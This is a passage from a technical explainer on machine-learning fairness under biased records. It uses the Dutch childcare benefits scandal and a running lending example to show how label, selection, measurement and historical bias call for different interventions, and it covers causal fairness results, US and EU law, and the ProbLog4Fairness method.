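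According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from 2022, 21 percent of the childcare applicants the model selected lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4 percent of all recipients. Only 23 percent of those selected had a partner, compared with 86 percent of all recipients. The ministry said this pattern arose partly because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but that it could not rule out bias.

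Staff lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of the selected cases. This rate doesn't show that the model worked, because it comes from the same staff decisions and includes nobody the model passed over. To find out whether foreigners really made more errors, the office would have had to compare the groups among randomly chosen applications and check the verdicts.

Lacking Dutch nationality originally raised an applicant's risk score, but the effect shrank over time, and the office dropped the indicator for childcare in October 2018. The ministry explained that the model had received more examples of correct applications from foreigners, which would be consistent with an unrepresentative early sample. But it also said that the office had offered more help, including in other languages, which could have reduced real errors. The two changes overlapped, so we can't tell from the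 decline which was responsible. According to the 2022 analysis, the indicators and their weights also changed too often for anyone to isolate the effect of a single indicator.

The legal verdict didn't depend on the answer. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020) that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office could have used less intrusive means. The model was only one part of the scandal. It selected more than 80,000 people for checks on childcare or rent benefits, and by early 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims.

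### What the data can rule out

The data can still count against some explanations. Favier and colleagues combine label bias and selection bias with their two assumptions about the fair world, and work out what the biased data must look like in each case:

| | Groups have equal outcome rates (Y ⟂ A) | People with the same features have equal outcome rates (Y ⟂ A \| X) |
|---|---|---|
| **Label bias** | The ranges of possible true rates for the two groups overlap | One group's recorded rates are a linear function of the other's |
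| **Selection bias** | No restriction | One group's odds are a constant multiple of the other's |

The ranges in the top left cell follow from the limits on the clerks' error rates. As long as the records are right more often than chance, a group's true rate of favourable outcomes is at least

1 − P(Ỹ=0 | A=a) / (highest P(Ỹ=0 | x, a) for any features x)

and at most

P(Ỹ=1 | A=a) / (highest P(Ỹ=1 | x, a) for any features x)

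In the label bias version of the lending example, this gives a range of 0.21 to 0.75 for women and 0.33 to 0.75 for men. The ranges overlap, as they should, but they also overlap in the measurement bias and historical bias versions, so the test can't tell the three apart. The test is informative only when some people's outcomes are nearly certain.

The linear test can't be used here either, because job status has only two values and a line can pass through any two points. The odds test works with two values. When the bank deletes records, women's odds are half of men's in both rows. Under label bias, women's odds are 0.38 times men's among people with stable jobs and 0.64 times among the rest. Selection bias of this simple kind can't produce two different ratios if women and men with the same job status truly repay equally often.

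### Degrees and sex

Favier and colleagues illustrate the tests with an invented dataset of 100 candidates, in which the only feature is the candidate's degree:

| Favourable outcomes | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

The first hypothesis is that there is label bias and that men and women have equal true rates. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable label, and every man with a bachelor's degree has an unfavourable one. If the recorder had made random mistakes about men, some labels in those two rows would differ from the rest. The men's labels must therefore be correct, so the men's true rate is 45/63, or 0.71.

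No woman with a bachelor's degree has a favourable label, so the recorder never turns an unfavourable outcome into a favourable one for women. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have favourable labels, so the recorder correctly records at least two thirds of women's favourable outcomes. The 10 favourable labels therefore correspond to at most 15 true favourable outcomes among the 37 women, a rate of 0.41. This is below the men's rate, so this combination of assumptions fails.

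(The proof treats the condition that records are right more often than chance as if it cost nothing, but the result needs it. If every man's label were reversed, the men's true rate would be 18/63, or 0.29, which is within the women's range of 0.27 to 0.41.)

Assume instead that men and women with the same degree have equal true rates. The recorded rates for men are 0, 0.75 and 1. Women's recorded rates are exactly two thirds as high in each row, at 0, 0.5 and 0.67. Label bias easily explains this if the recorder misses a third of women's favourable outcomes. Women's overall true rate is then 15/37. It remains below the men's because fewer women have higher degrees, a difference that is acceptable in this version of the fair world.

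A second invented dataset gives the opposite result. From the lowest degree to the highest, men's rates are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, and women's are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The ranges for the true rates overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so label bias with equal overall rates is possible. But no line relates the two sets of rates, because they are equal at the lowest and highest degrees and differ at the middle one.

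The first dataset also fits selection bias with equal overall rates, because any dataset would. If the men's data are complete, about 57 women with favourable outcomes would have to be missing, which is a lot for a dataset that contains only 37 women. The organisation's own lists of candidates could probably show whether they are missing.

### Why many error rates fit

Passing a test does not tell the analyst how large the bias was. The degree data are unusual in this respect, because the certain outcomes pin down the men's error rates. In the label bias version of the lending example, recorded repayment rates are 0.8 and 0.4 for men and 0.6 and 0.3 for women. Even if the analyst knows that men and women with the same job truly repay equally often, all of these histories fit perfectly:

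| Men's repayments missed | Men's defaults recorded as repaid | Women's repayments missed | Women's defaults recorded as repaid | True repayment rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| 20% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 1 and 0.5 |
| 0% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 0.75 and 0.25 |

The data determine how the women's records relate to the men's, but not how accurate either set is. A bank with a lending threshold of 0.65 makes the same decisions in all three cases. With a threshold of 0.45, it should accept applicants without stable jobs only in the second case.

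Selection bias leaves the same kind of gap, because only the ratio of the two groups' δ can be estimated from the data. If women's recorded odds of repayment are half of men's, the bank may have lost the records of half of the women's repaid loans or half of the men's defaults. True repayment rates are 0.8 and 0.4 in the first case and 0.67 and 0.25 in the second.

Favier and colleagues suggest a practical version of the tests. The analyst trains a model that uses the sensitive attribute, switches that attribute for each person and compares the two scores. A strong linear correlation between the scores points to label bias, and one between their odds points to selection bias. But these two patterns look very similar. If men's rates are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and selection halves women's odds, the correlation between the men's and women's rates is still 0.997. With enough data, plotting the scores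 and looking for a curve would be more informative.

A failed test is also ambiguous, because the assumed bias mechanism, the assumption about the fair world, or both could be wrong. All the tests assume that the bias depends only on the outcome and the group, so the linear test can fail if clerks are harder on women without steady work.

### Evidence that settles the matter

Collecting a new kind of data usually helps more than further analysis of the existing data. In the example where measurement and historical bias give the same table, the bank can phone the employers of a random sample of the women recorded as lacking a stable job. If the proxy is at fault, two in seven of these women do have a stable job, and the chance that all 14 women in a sample lack one is below 1 percent. Calls about 14 women could therefore distinguish the two graphs, while a million more rows of the same data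 would not. To check for label bias, the bank can compare a random sample of loans with the original statements.

Checking for selection bias requires finding out who is missing from the data. The bank's ledger will show 500 loans to women, while the file contains only 350. A representative sample helps even if it lacks outcome labels. Favier and colleagues discuss an earlier simulation in which most of the fairness methods stopped working as selection bias grew. The one method whose performance stayed constant measured its parity gap on an unbiased, unlabeled sample.

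A change in recording practice can serve as an experiment. Suppose the bank starts to count parental leave as employment. The share of women recorded as having stable jobs will jump from 30 to 50 percent within a month if the proxy caused the gap, but will hardly move if employers caused it. Likewise, if software replaces the clerks, women's recorded repayment rate will rise only if the clerks were at fault. The bank should introduce the change at some branches before others so that it can separate the effect from anything else that happened that month, which the Dutch benefits office could not do.

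When a bank sees repayments only from the people it accepts, it can lend to a random sample of those it would normally reject. Chance then decides who enters the data, so the arrows from sex and creditworthiness into K are removed for that sample. Suppose the bank has always turned away women without a recorded stable job. If the proxy is at fault and women who actually lack stable jobs repay at a rate of 0.4, about 51 of every 100 women sampled will repay, compared with 40 if employers are at fault. With 100 loans, chance typically shifts the count by about five, so the bank might need 300 loans to tell the two explanations apart. If the bank gains $100 on each repaid loan and loses $100 on each default, the 300 loans would cost it $6,000 at a true repayment rate of 0.4, and 180 women would default.

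Random acceptance can't distinguish between every pair of graphs. If women without stable jobs truly repay at 0.24, the experiment will find a repayment rate of 0.4 whichever graph is right, so the bank has to check their jobs instead.

A benefits office can do the equivalent by checking some applications at random, and the 2022 Dutch analysis recommends random samples or control groups for future models. But under the old system, families whose new applications were selected for a check sometimes waited months for their first payment, so an office that checks at random should pay families while it checks their applications.

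## Matching standard fairness interventions to the graph

An analyst who has settled on a graph will often look for a remedy in a software library. These libraries offer many interventions, most of them variants of six ideas:

- Deleting the sensitive attribute means training the model without A.
- Relabelling changes some recorded labels before training, until the groups have equal rates of favourable labels.
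- Reweighting leaves the labels alone but makes some records count for more in training.
- A parity constraint penalises the model during training if the groups differ on a chosen metric.
- Group thresholds apply a different cut-off to each group's scores after training.
- Fair representation learning trains a neural network to keep information about A out of its internal summary of each person.

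Each of them can help with one kind of bias and do harm with another.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

Take the three versions of the lending example from the previous section, with strict clerks, a faulty proxy or discriminating employers. The bank trains one model on job status and sex and another on job status alone. These are the average scores:

| | Men, A kept | Women, A kept | Men, A deleted | Women, A deleted |
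|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Measurement bias | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.567 |
| Historical bias | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

Under label bias, deletion equalises the groups, but does so by splitting the clerks' error between them. Each group's average should be 0.6. As before, everyone with a stable job scores 0.7, so a bank with a threshold of 0.65 makes the right decisions, but one with a threshold of 0.75 rejects them all.

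Under measurement bias, deleting sex from the model's inputs creates a gap that wasn't there before. The bank's records list 250 men and 350 women as having no stable job. Of these 600 people, 280 repay, so the model without sex gives them all a score of 0.467. That is too high for the men, who repay at a rate of 0.4, and too low for the women, who repay at 0.514. If the bank lends to people who score above 0.5, it accepts all 350 women when the model uses sex and rejects them all when it doesn't.

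Under historical bias, men and women with the same job status repay equally often, so a bank that deletes sex from its model's inputs and reports that the model is now "blind" will get the same predictions as before.

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure the damage in the second case as the absolute gap between the groups' average predictions minus the absolute gap between their average labels. With measurement bias and no A, this introduced gap is 0.067 − 0 = 0.067. They prove that training creates no incentive to introduce such a gap if the model can use A and the loss rewards predicting the expected outcome, as squared error does.

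The guarantee covers scores and can fail for yes-or-no predictions. In the paper's example, 80 percent of male applicants and 20 percent of female applicants have a maths degree, and the rest have a statistics degree. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51 percent of the time and statisticians 49 percent. Men therefore pass only 1.2 percentage points more often than women, but a model limited to pass-or-fail predictions will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, which widens the gap to 60 points.

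### Which metric fits which graph

Nobody can observe whether a prediction would have changed if a person had belonged to the other group, but anyone with the data can compute a group metric. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when the two kinds of fairness coincide. A counterfactually fair model can depend only on the part of the features that A doesn't influence. Whether its predictions are independent of A, and under what conditions, then follows from the paths in the graph. They discuss three cases:

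- With label bias, which they call measurement error, the graph is X → Y → Ỹ ← A. The path between X and A is closed at the collider Ỹ, so fair predictions are independent of A. This is demographic parity.
- With selection on the label, the graph is X → Y → K ← A, where K is 1 for everyone in the data. That opens the path between X and A, and holding Y fixed closes it again. Fair predictions are therefore independent of A among people with the same outcome, which is equalized odds.
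- With selection on the features, the graph is A → K ← X → Y. The open path from A to Y now passes through X, so people with the same fair prediction have the same outcome rate whatever their group. This is calibration.

The lending example reproduces all three. A bank approves everyone with a stable job, and sex has no influence on who has one. For selection on the label, the bank has lost the records of half of the women who repaid. For selection on the features, only three in seven women with stable jobs apply, while all the others do. The bank then computes the metrics from its own file:

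| | Approved | Approved among recorded repayers | Approved among recorded defaulters | Recorded repayment rate of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 67% | 25% | 80% |
| Women, label bias | 50% | 67% | 36% | 60% |
| Women, selection on the label | 43% | 67% | 25% | 67% |
| Women, selection on the features | 30% | 46% | 12.5% | 80% |

The same fair rule fails two of the three metrics in every case, so an auditor who picks a metric without looking at the graph will usually conclude that the rule is unfair.

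The result depends on three assumptions, including that nothing influences both A and the other variables and that the link between A and the label is purely spurious. A purely spurious link means that once A is known, only the part of the features that A doesn't influence helps predict the label. This excludes measurement bias and historical bias, because a woman's recorded job status helps predict repayment even though her sex has affected it. The correspondence therefore covers only label bias and selection bias.

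The remaining assumption is that no two influences cancel exactly. A bank could equalise approval rates by favouring men with one feature and women with another, which would achieve demographic parity without counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers use existing tools for group fairness to enforce counterfactual fairness. This is riskier than using the metrics as a test, because a constraint can push a model towards the cancellation that the assumption rules out.

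### Accuracy in the biased data and in the target

Anthis and Veitch also prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair model on the biased data is the most accurate model of any kind in the unbiased distribution if selection is on the features, or if selection is on the label and the overall outcome rate is the same in both distributions. In the example of the lost records, the outcome rates differ, since the overall repayment rate in the file is 0.53 instead of 0.6. A model that omits sex gives scores of 0.75 and 0.33 where the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4.

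The theorem doesn't cover label bias, where the result depends entirely on how the clerks turned true labels into recorded ones. The average of 0.525 in the deletion table is an example.

They tried this out on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records for predicting income. They assigned an artificial sensitive attribute at random, let it alter one feature, and treated the result as the unbiased target. Then they made three biased versions and trained three models on each. One used A and one left it out. The third predicted each person's outcome twice with the first model, once for each value of A, and averaged the two answers using the groups' shares in the population. The table gives their accuracy in the target, next to that of a model trained on the target itself:

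| Bias in the training data | Uses A | Leaves A out | Averages over A | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label bias | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With label bias, the models' ranking reversed when they were scored against the biased labels. The model that used A scored 82.8 percent and the averaging model 77.0 percent, so a developer who judged them by the available labels would have chosen the worst one. The averaging model still fell almost five points short of the score possible with correct labels, so it is a poor substitute for an audit.

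Averaging has one advantage over deletion. If a bank deletes sex but keeps first names, the model can use the names to learn how strict the clerks were. If sex is an input during training, the names add no information about the clerks' strictness, and averaging then removes the effect of sex.

### Constraints on biased records

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan tested whether fairness reduces accuracy, using data for which they knew both the biased and the unbiased labels. Some of the data was wholly simulated, and some came from the COMPAS records, whose labels they treated as correct and then corrupted. They trained one of their fair classifiers with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.

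The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary classifier when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the unbiased labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias. However, Wick and colleagues had built equal outcome rates into the data. When they used COMPAS records in which the groups' rates differed, fairness reduced accuracy at low levels of label bias and improved it only when the bias was severe.

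Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, gave a proof for one constraint, equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates and does not restrict false positives. In the lending example, suppose the bank earns $35 on a repaid loan and loses $65 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.65. According to the clerks' file, lending to the 250 men with stable jobs earns $3,750 and lending to the 250 women with stable jobs loses $1,250, so a bank that trusts the file lends only to the men.

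Equal opportunity forbids this because it requires the bank to approve the same share of recorded repayers in each group. The bank's best option is then to approve everyone with a stable job, for a total of $2,500 according to its records. This is the right rule, and the bank has found it without knowing the clerks' error rate.

Equal opportunity works because the clerks' errors fall on repayers at random. The 225 women recorded as repaying are then a fair sample of the 300 who did, and two thirds of each group have stable jobs. Losing the records of repaid loans at random also leaves this share unchanged. Demographic parity on the file would work only under the label bias, and equalized odds only under the lost records, as the table of metrics above shows. Blum and Stangl find that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier under a wider range of biases than the other two.

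Their conditions are demanding, though. The best classifier must approve equal shares of both groups and make errors at the same rate in each, and the errors must be spread evenly. The advantaged group must also be large enough. If only 150 men apply, the 75 with stable jobs earn the bank $1,125, which doesn't cover the apparent loss on the women, so the bank's recorded profit is highest if it rejects everyone. And if the clerks are harder on women without steady work, as in an earlier example, 175 of the 225 women recorded as repaying have stable jobs. The correct rule then approves 78 percent of these women, compared with 67 percent of the men who repay, and violates the constraint.

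*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends this result to other fairness constraints, bias models and data distributions. For equal opportunity, the result holds for any data distribution if the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust and the bias meets certain conditions.

Historical bias does not meet that requirement. The most accurate rule approves 67 percent of the men who repay and 46 percent of the women who repay. To equalise these rates without rejecting more men, the bank would have to lend to about 133 women without stable jobs, and 80 of them would default. The bank may have good reasons to make some of those loans, but the constraint would not be correcting an error in the data.

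### Reweighting and relabelling

Blum and Stangl also consider giving extra weight to the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes until its outcome rate matches the other group's. In the lending example, the bank raises the weight of each recorded repayment by a woman until women's overall rate is 0.6:

| | Weight of each repayment by a woman | Women's score with a stable job | Women's score without one |
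|---|---|---|---|
| Selection on the label | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Label bias | 1.83 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Measurement bias | 1 | 0.8 | 0.514 |
| Historical bias | 1.38 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

Reweighting corrects exactly for the lost records, because each surviving repayment also represents a missing one. With label bias, it gets the average right but leaves individual scores slightly wrong. With measurement bias, it does nothing, because women already repay at a rate of 0.6. With historical bias, it makes the model predict that women with stable jobs repay more often than men with stable jobs, which is false in both the real world and this example's FiND world.

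Favier and colleagues show in general why a common form of reweighting, which makes the label independent of the group in the weighted data, can undo selection bias. Both multiply each group's odds of a positive label by a constant. The experimental support is weaker. In Wick and colleagues' test with selection bias, reweighting overcompensated and became unfair to the advantaged group, though a fifth of the relevant labels were also biased. In Favier and colleagues' simulations, reweighting performed worse than they had expected, even on selection bias. They couldn't explain this, but suspect that the random forests they trained respond weakly to weights.

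Relabelling is meant to correct label bias, but it requires guessing which labels are wrong. The clerks recorded 75 of the women's repayments as defaults, 50 of them among women with stable jobs. A program that raises women's recorded repayment rate to 0.6 will also change 75 labels. If it picks the women with the highest scores, all 75 will have stable jobs, and the repayment rate for women with stable jobs will be 0.9 in the new data instead of the true 0.8. The rate for women without stable jobs will stay at the recorded 0.3.

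### Removing the group from the representation

Deleting the group attribute A achieves little when the inputs are images, because a network can often detect the group from the image itself. Fair representation learning tries to remove this information. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can't improve a model that is used on the same kind of data it was trained on.

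The argument is that the method can remove group information only if an ordinary network would have used it, which happens only if that information helps to predict the label in the training data. Removing it is harmless only if it doesn't help to predict the label in the test data. These two conditions can't both hold if the training and test data follow the same distribution.

They then tested the method where the distributions differ. In 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, they either left the training data clean, as a control, or corrupted one group's data in one of three ways. The test data were always clean. The method helped the corrupted group only when they had altered its images (a presentation disparity) and the network could easily tell the groups apart. When they changed labels or dropped cases, the method helped little. When the groups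 were hard to tell apart, it made predictions worse for both.

This result is consistent with the lending example, in which a model needs A (sex) to deal with a distorted feature, because the two cases differ in the data the model receives after training. Jones and colleagues tested on clean images, as if the bank had replaced its proxy with a proper check of people's jobs. If the bank keeps using the proxy, new applicants' records are distorted in the same way as the old ones, and removing sex can only hurt.

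### Tests on mixed and real data

The simulations so far isolate one or two mechanisms. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applications in 16 scenarios, varying the disadvantaged group's share of the population and the size of a penalty on its qualification scores. With ordinary training on a full dataset, a demographic parity constraint ranked first for fairness in all 16 scenarios, and an equalized odds constraint ranked first for predictive performance in 14. Automatic reweighting never ranked first for fairness or predictive performance.

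This is weak evidence for parity constraints. The fairness score includes the difference in approval rates, which the winning method minimises. The performance score compares predictions with the simulated loan decisions, which contain the penalty. Wick and colleagues had already pointed out this mistake. The groups also differed in wealth and employment in every scenario, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a method corrects biased decisions or overrides real differences.

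*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) compared matched and unmatched uses of the same methods more directly. It implemented twelve techniques and built synthetic clinical datasets, each with the bias a particular technique is meant to correct. Single techniques reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.018 on average and combinations by 0.033, with small losses in accuracy.

They next predicted strokes in 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, training on patients from some American states and testing on later patients from others. Only 22.3 percent of the runs with a single technique reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 0.072. Combining techniques widened it by 0.163 on average, though a few combinations worked well. For example, a random forest with reweighting and group-balanced sampling cut its gap from 0.063 to 0.014 and lost about one point on the main measure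 of predictive performance.

The stroke study can't establish whether the techniques failed because nobody had matched them to the bias in the data, since the mechanisms behind that bias are unknown. The training data also contained only 809 Black patients, and strokes were twice as common in the test data, so some of the variation could be chance or a change in the population. But the results are strong evidence against applying a fairness method by default. Baumann likewise found cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left some subgroups significantly worse off.

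### When a causal constraint makes everyone worse off

Choosing a causal definition of fairness doesn't remove this danger. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college that wants its students to graduate and also wants a diverse class. They prove that if the college must satisfy one of the common causal definitions, another policy would almost always produce more graduates and more diversity. The exceptions make up, in a precise mathematical sense, a vanishingly small part of the possible distributions. Under one prominent definition, the college has to admit every applicant with the same probability.

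The historical bias example shows how a sensible-sounding requirement can end in a lottery. Suppose the bank decides on the basis of sex and recorded job status, and counterfactual fairness requires that each kind of applicant would have the same chance of a loan had their sex been different. As before, every woman with a stable job would also have one as a man, so these women must have the same chance as men with stable jobs. Call it s. Of the men with stable jobs, two fifths would lack one as women. If w is the chance for women without a stable job, then

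s = 0.6 × s + 0.4 × w

which is true only if w = s. Men without a stable job would lack one as women too, so their chance must also be s. The bank has to ignore everything it knows.

If the bank has money for 400 loans, the lottery gives 200 to women and 200 to men, and 224 borrowers repay. It could instead lend to 190 men with stable jobs, all 150 women with stable jobs and 60 women without. Then 210 women get loans and 296 borrowers repay. Anyone who cares about repayment, lending to women or both will prefer this to the lottery.

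Anthis and Veitch's result offers a partial reply. If the records are biased, accuracy should be judged on the unbiased distribution, where the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness can vanish. That is convincing for selection bias but doesn't help in this example, where the lost repayments are real. A defender could also say that people have a claim not to be judged by the effects of their sex, whatever the totals. The theorem doesn't refute that view, because the theorem concerns people who care about results. But it is hard to see what an applicant gains from a right that reduces her chance of getting a loan she could repay.

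Treating some influences as fair helps a little. If job status counts as a resolving variable, the bank may lend to everyone with a stable job. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that path-specific constraints like this are almost always dominated too. Their argument is a good reason not to impose counterfactual fairness on decisions as a hard rule. It is a much weaker argument against using the graph to correct the records, because the bank can then pursue its goals openly with better forecasts.

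### What the law allows

The best statistical remedy may be illegal. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider sex or race when evaluating creditworthiness. Outside mortgage lending, it also generally stops them from asking about either, with exceptions such as tests of their own compliance. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. Group-specific thresholds and models that take A as an input are therefore legally risky, even when they only correct an error in the records.

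American courts often reason in causal terms. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that a racial disparity in death sentences was not enough without evidence that race had played a part. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that counterfactual fairness can be understood as a formal version of the ban on disparate treatment. But a lender that adds sex to its model to correct a proxy is also basing its treatment of applicants on sex, so good intentions may not protect it. Correcting the proxy itself, by counting parental leave as employment for everyone, is safer. The legal position is less clear for a lender that uses sex only to repair its training data and then deploys a model that doesn't use it.

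The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It exceptionally allows their providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data wouldn't suffice and they follow strict safeguards, including deleting the data afterwards. Sex isn't in this category, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and postponing the high-risk rules, so lenders need to check the text in force. The permission covers only detecting and correcting bias, while equality law determines whether a bank may treat men and women differently in the decision itself.

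### From mechanism to intervention

The table assumes that the analyst has already looked for better records, which are preferable to any of these interventions when they exist.

| Mechanism | Intervention | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias, with an audited sample | Correct the labels with the error rates, then train without A | The error rates don't vary with features that the correction ignores |
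| Label bias, without an audit | Equal opportunity or demographic parity constraint | The groups truly have equal outcome rates, and the errors fall at random on people with the same true outcome |
| Label bias, if only the ranking or a low threshold matters | Delete A, or average over it | People with the same features have the same true outcome rate; for deletion, no other feature reveals A |
| Measurement bias, with the same record still in use | Keep A, or replace it with the cause of the distortion, such as leave | The bank has outcomes for both groups, and the law permits the input |
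| Measurement bias in images that will be clean in future | Fair representation learning | The network can easily tell the groups apart |
| Historical bias | Keep the accurate forecast and change the decision or people's circumstances | Someone agrees to bear the cost, and any group threshold is lawful |
| Selection on the label | Reweight the records | The analyst knows how many records are missing, or the groups truly have equal outcome rates; absence depends only on group and outcome |
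| Selection on the features | Train as usual, without a parity constraint | The data include enough people with every combination of features |
| Unknown or mixed | Collect the evidence that separates the graphs before intervening | The decision can wait, or the bank can use a small random trial |

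## Training a classifier with the bias mechanism written in

Instead of using a fairness constraint to specify what a model's predictions should look like, an analyst who has a graph and some error rates can specify how the records went wrong and train the model to correct for those errors. In the lending example, which has a single feature, this only requires dividing the women's recorded rate by 0.75, as shown earlier. Real files have so many features that hardly any two borrowers match, so the bank would first have to estimate each woman's recorded rate with a model. Dividing any estimate above 0.75 by 0.75 would then give a "true" probability above 1. Adriaensen and colleagues' method, ProbLog4Fairness, combines the estimate and the correction in one step.

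### The mechanism as a short program

ProbLog is a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. A program for the strict clerks needs three lines:

```
h(X) :: repaid(X).
0.25 :: missed(X) :- woman(X).
recorded(X) :- repaid(X), not missed(X).
```

The double colon attaches a probability to a fact, the sign `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". In the first line, a neural network h takes the borrower's features and gives the probability that the borrower truly repaid. The second line sets the probability that clerks miss a woman's repayment to 0.25. The third line is the rule that the file shows a repayment if the borrower repaid and the clerk didn't miss it.

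ProbLog finds the probability of a statement by adding the probabilities of every combination of facts that makes it true. If h gives a woman a score of 0.8, her file shows a repayment with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The second line doesn't apply to a man with the same score, so his probability stays at 0.8.

The full template for label bias uses all four error rates introduced earlier, two for each group. It also has a second rule, under which the file shows a repayment if the borrower defaulted and the clerk wrongly recorded one. An analyst can delete the line for an error that never happens, or add a line for another source, such as typing mistakes that affect everybody.

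An extension called DeepProbLog trains the network h by comparing the program's output with the recorded label and passing the adjustment back through the rules. Training therefore uses only the biased labels, but the output of h represents the true label. Sex already appears in the second line of the program, so h doesn't need it as an input if the analyst believes that sex has no bearing on true repayment.

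### One training step by hand

Take a woman with a stable job whom the clerks recorded as a defaulter, and suppose that early in training h gives her a score of 0.6. The record could have come about in two ways. She may have repaid and the clerk missed it, which has probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, or she may really have defaulted, which has probability 0.4. Given the record, the probability that she repaid is therefore

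0.15 / (0.15 + 0.4) = 0.27

An ordinary classifier is trained as if the record were true, so training pushes her score from 0.6 towards 0. With the program, training pushes it towards 0.27. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the record. The strength of the push is the slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds of the score, which equals the difference between the score and its target, so it falls from 0.6 to 0.33. A man with the same record still has a target of 0. Anyone recorded as repaying has a target of 1, because this program has no rule for falsely recorded repayments.

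The pushes cancel out when the score reaches 0.8. At that score, the target for a woman with a stable job and a recorded default is 0.2/0.4, or one half. The 250 women with stable jobs have 150 recorded repayments and 100 recorded defaults. Each default counts as half a repayment, so the women's targets add up to 200. The 250 men's targets also add up to 200, so the average target is 400/500, or 0.8. If the bank had only deleted sex from the data, the score would have settled at 0.7.

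### What stays in place for new applicants

After training on biased labels, the bank drops the program and uses h alone, because it wants to know whether a new applicant will repay and no clerk has recorded anything about that yet.

With measurement bias, the program goes on the input side of the classifier, between the recorded features and the true ones. For a woman with no stable job on file, it averages the scores h would give her with and without a stable job, using the earlier weights of 0.286 and 0.714. Training compares this average with her actual repayment. The bank has to keep this part of the program if it still uses the faulty proxy for new applicants, but it can use h alone if it has switched to a reliable check of people's jobs.

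The number of versions of each person doubles with every doubtful feature. Adriaensen and colleagues allowed for errors in four features, which gives 16 versions. Twenty doubtful features would give more than a million, so an analyst should include only features there is reason to distrust.

For historical bias, they train on the data as they are and use the measurement program only for predictions.

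### Tests on simulated data

Adriaensen and colleagues first tested the method on simulated datasets of 10,000 people, adapting the generator from *Bias on Demand*. Each person had four yes-or-no features, such as high income and related advantages like education. The label was favourable if a weighted sum of these features plus random noise exceeded a threshold. For the disadvantaged group, the researchers then switched favourable values to unfavourable ones, with varying probability, in the label, the recorded features, or the features used to compute the label.

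They compared their classifier with one trained on the unbiased data, one trained on the biased data, and three standard methods: deleting A, relabelling, and group thresholds for demographic parity. They scored every classifier against unbiased labels. Under each kind of bias, the classifier with the program came close to the one trained on unbiased data in both accuracy and the gap between the groups' average predictions. The standard methods generally closed the gap but were less accurate. However, the program contained the correct mechanism and the exact probability of bias, so the experiment tested the method under ideal conditions.

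A more revealing experiment combined a real difference between the groups with biased labels. Suppose that women's actual repayment rate is 0.5, because of costs the features don't capture, while men's is 0.6. The clerks miss a quarter of women's repayments, so the recorded rate for women is 0.375. A good correction should raise women's average to 0.5 but no higher. In the simulation, the program made the equivalent correction, while the standard methods removed the whole gap, including the real part.

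Sex must now be an input to h as well as part of the mechanism, and only the error rate determines how much of the gap the program attributes to each. With a rate of 0.25, it attributes part of the gap to the clerks and the rest to real hardship. If the analyst enters 0.375 instead, the same data imply that women repay at 0.6 and that the clerks caused the entire gap.

### Students with two sets of labels

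Real datasets rarely include both a biased label and the true one. *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents one that does. It describes 856 high school students, half of them boys, and includes their real exam results. The biased labels are volunteers' guesses about how the students had done.

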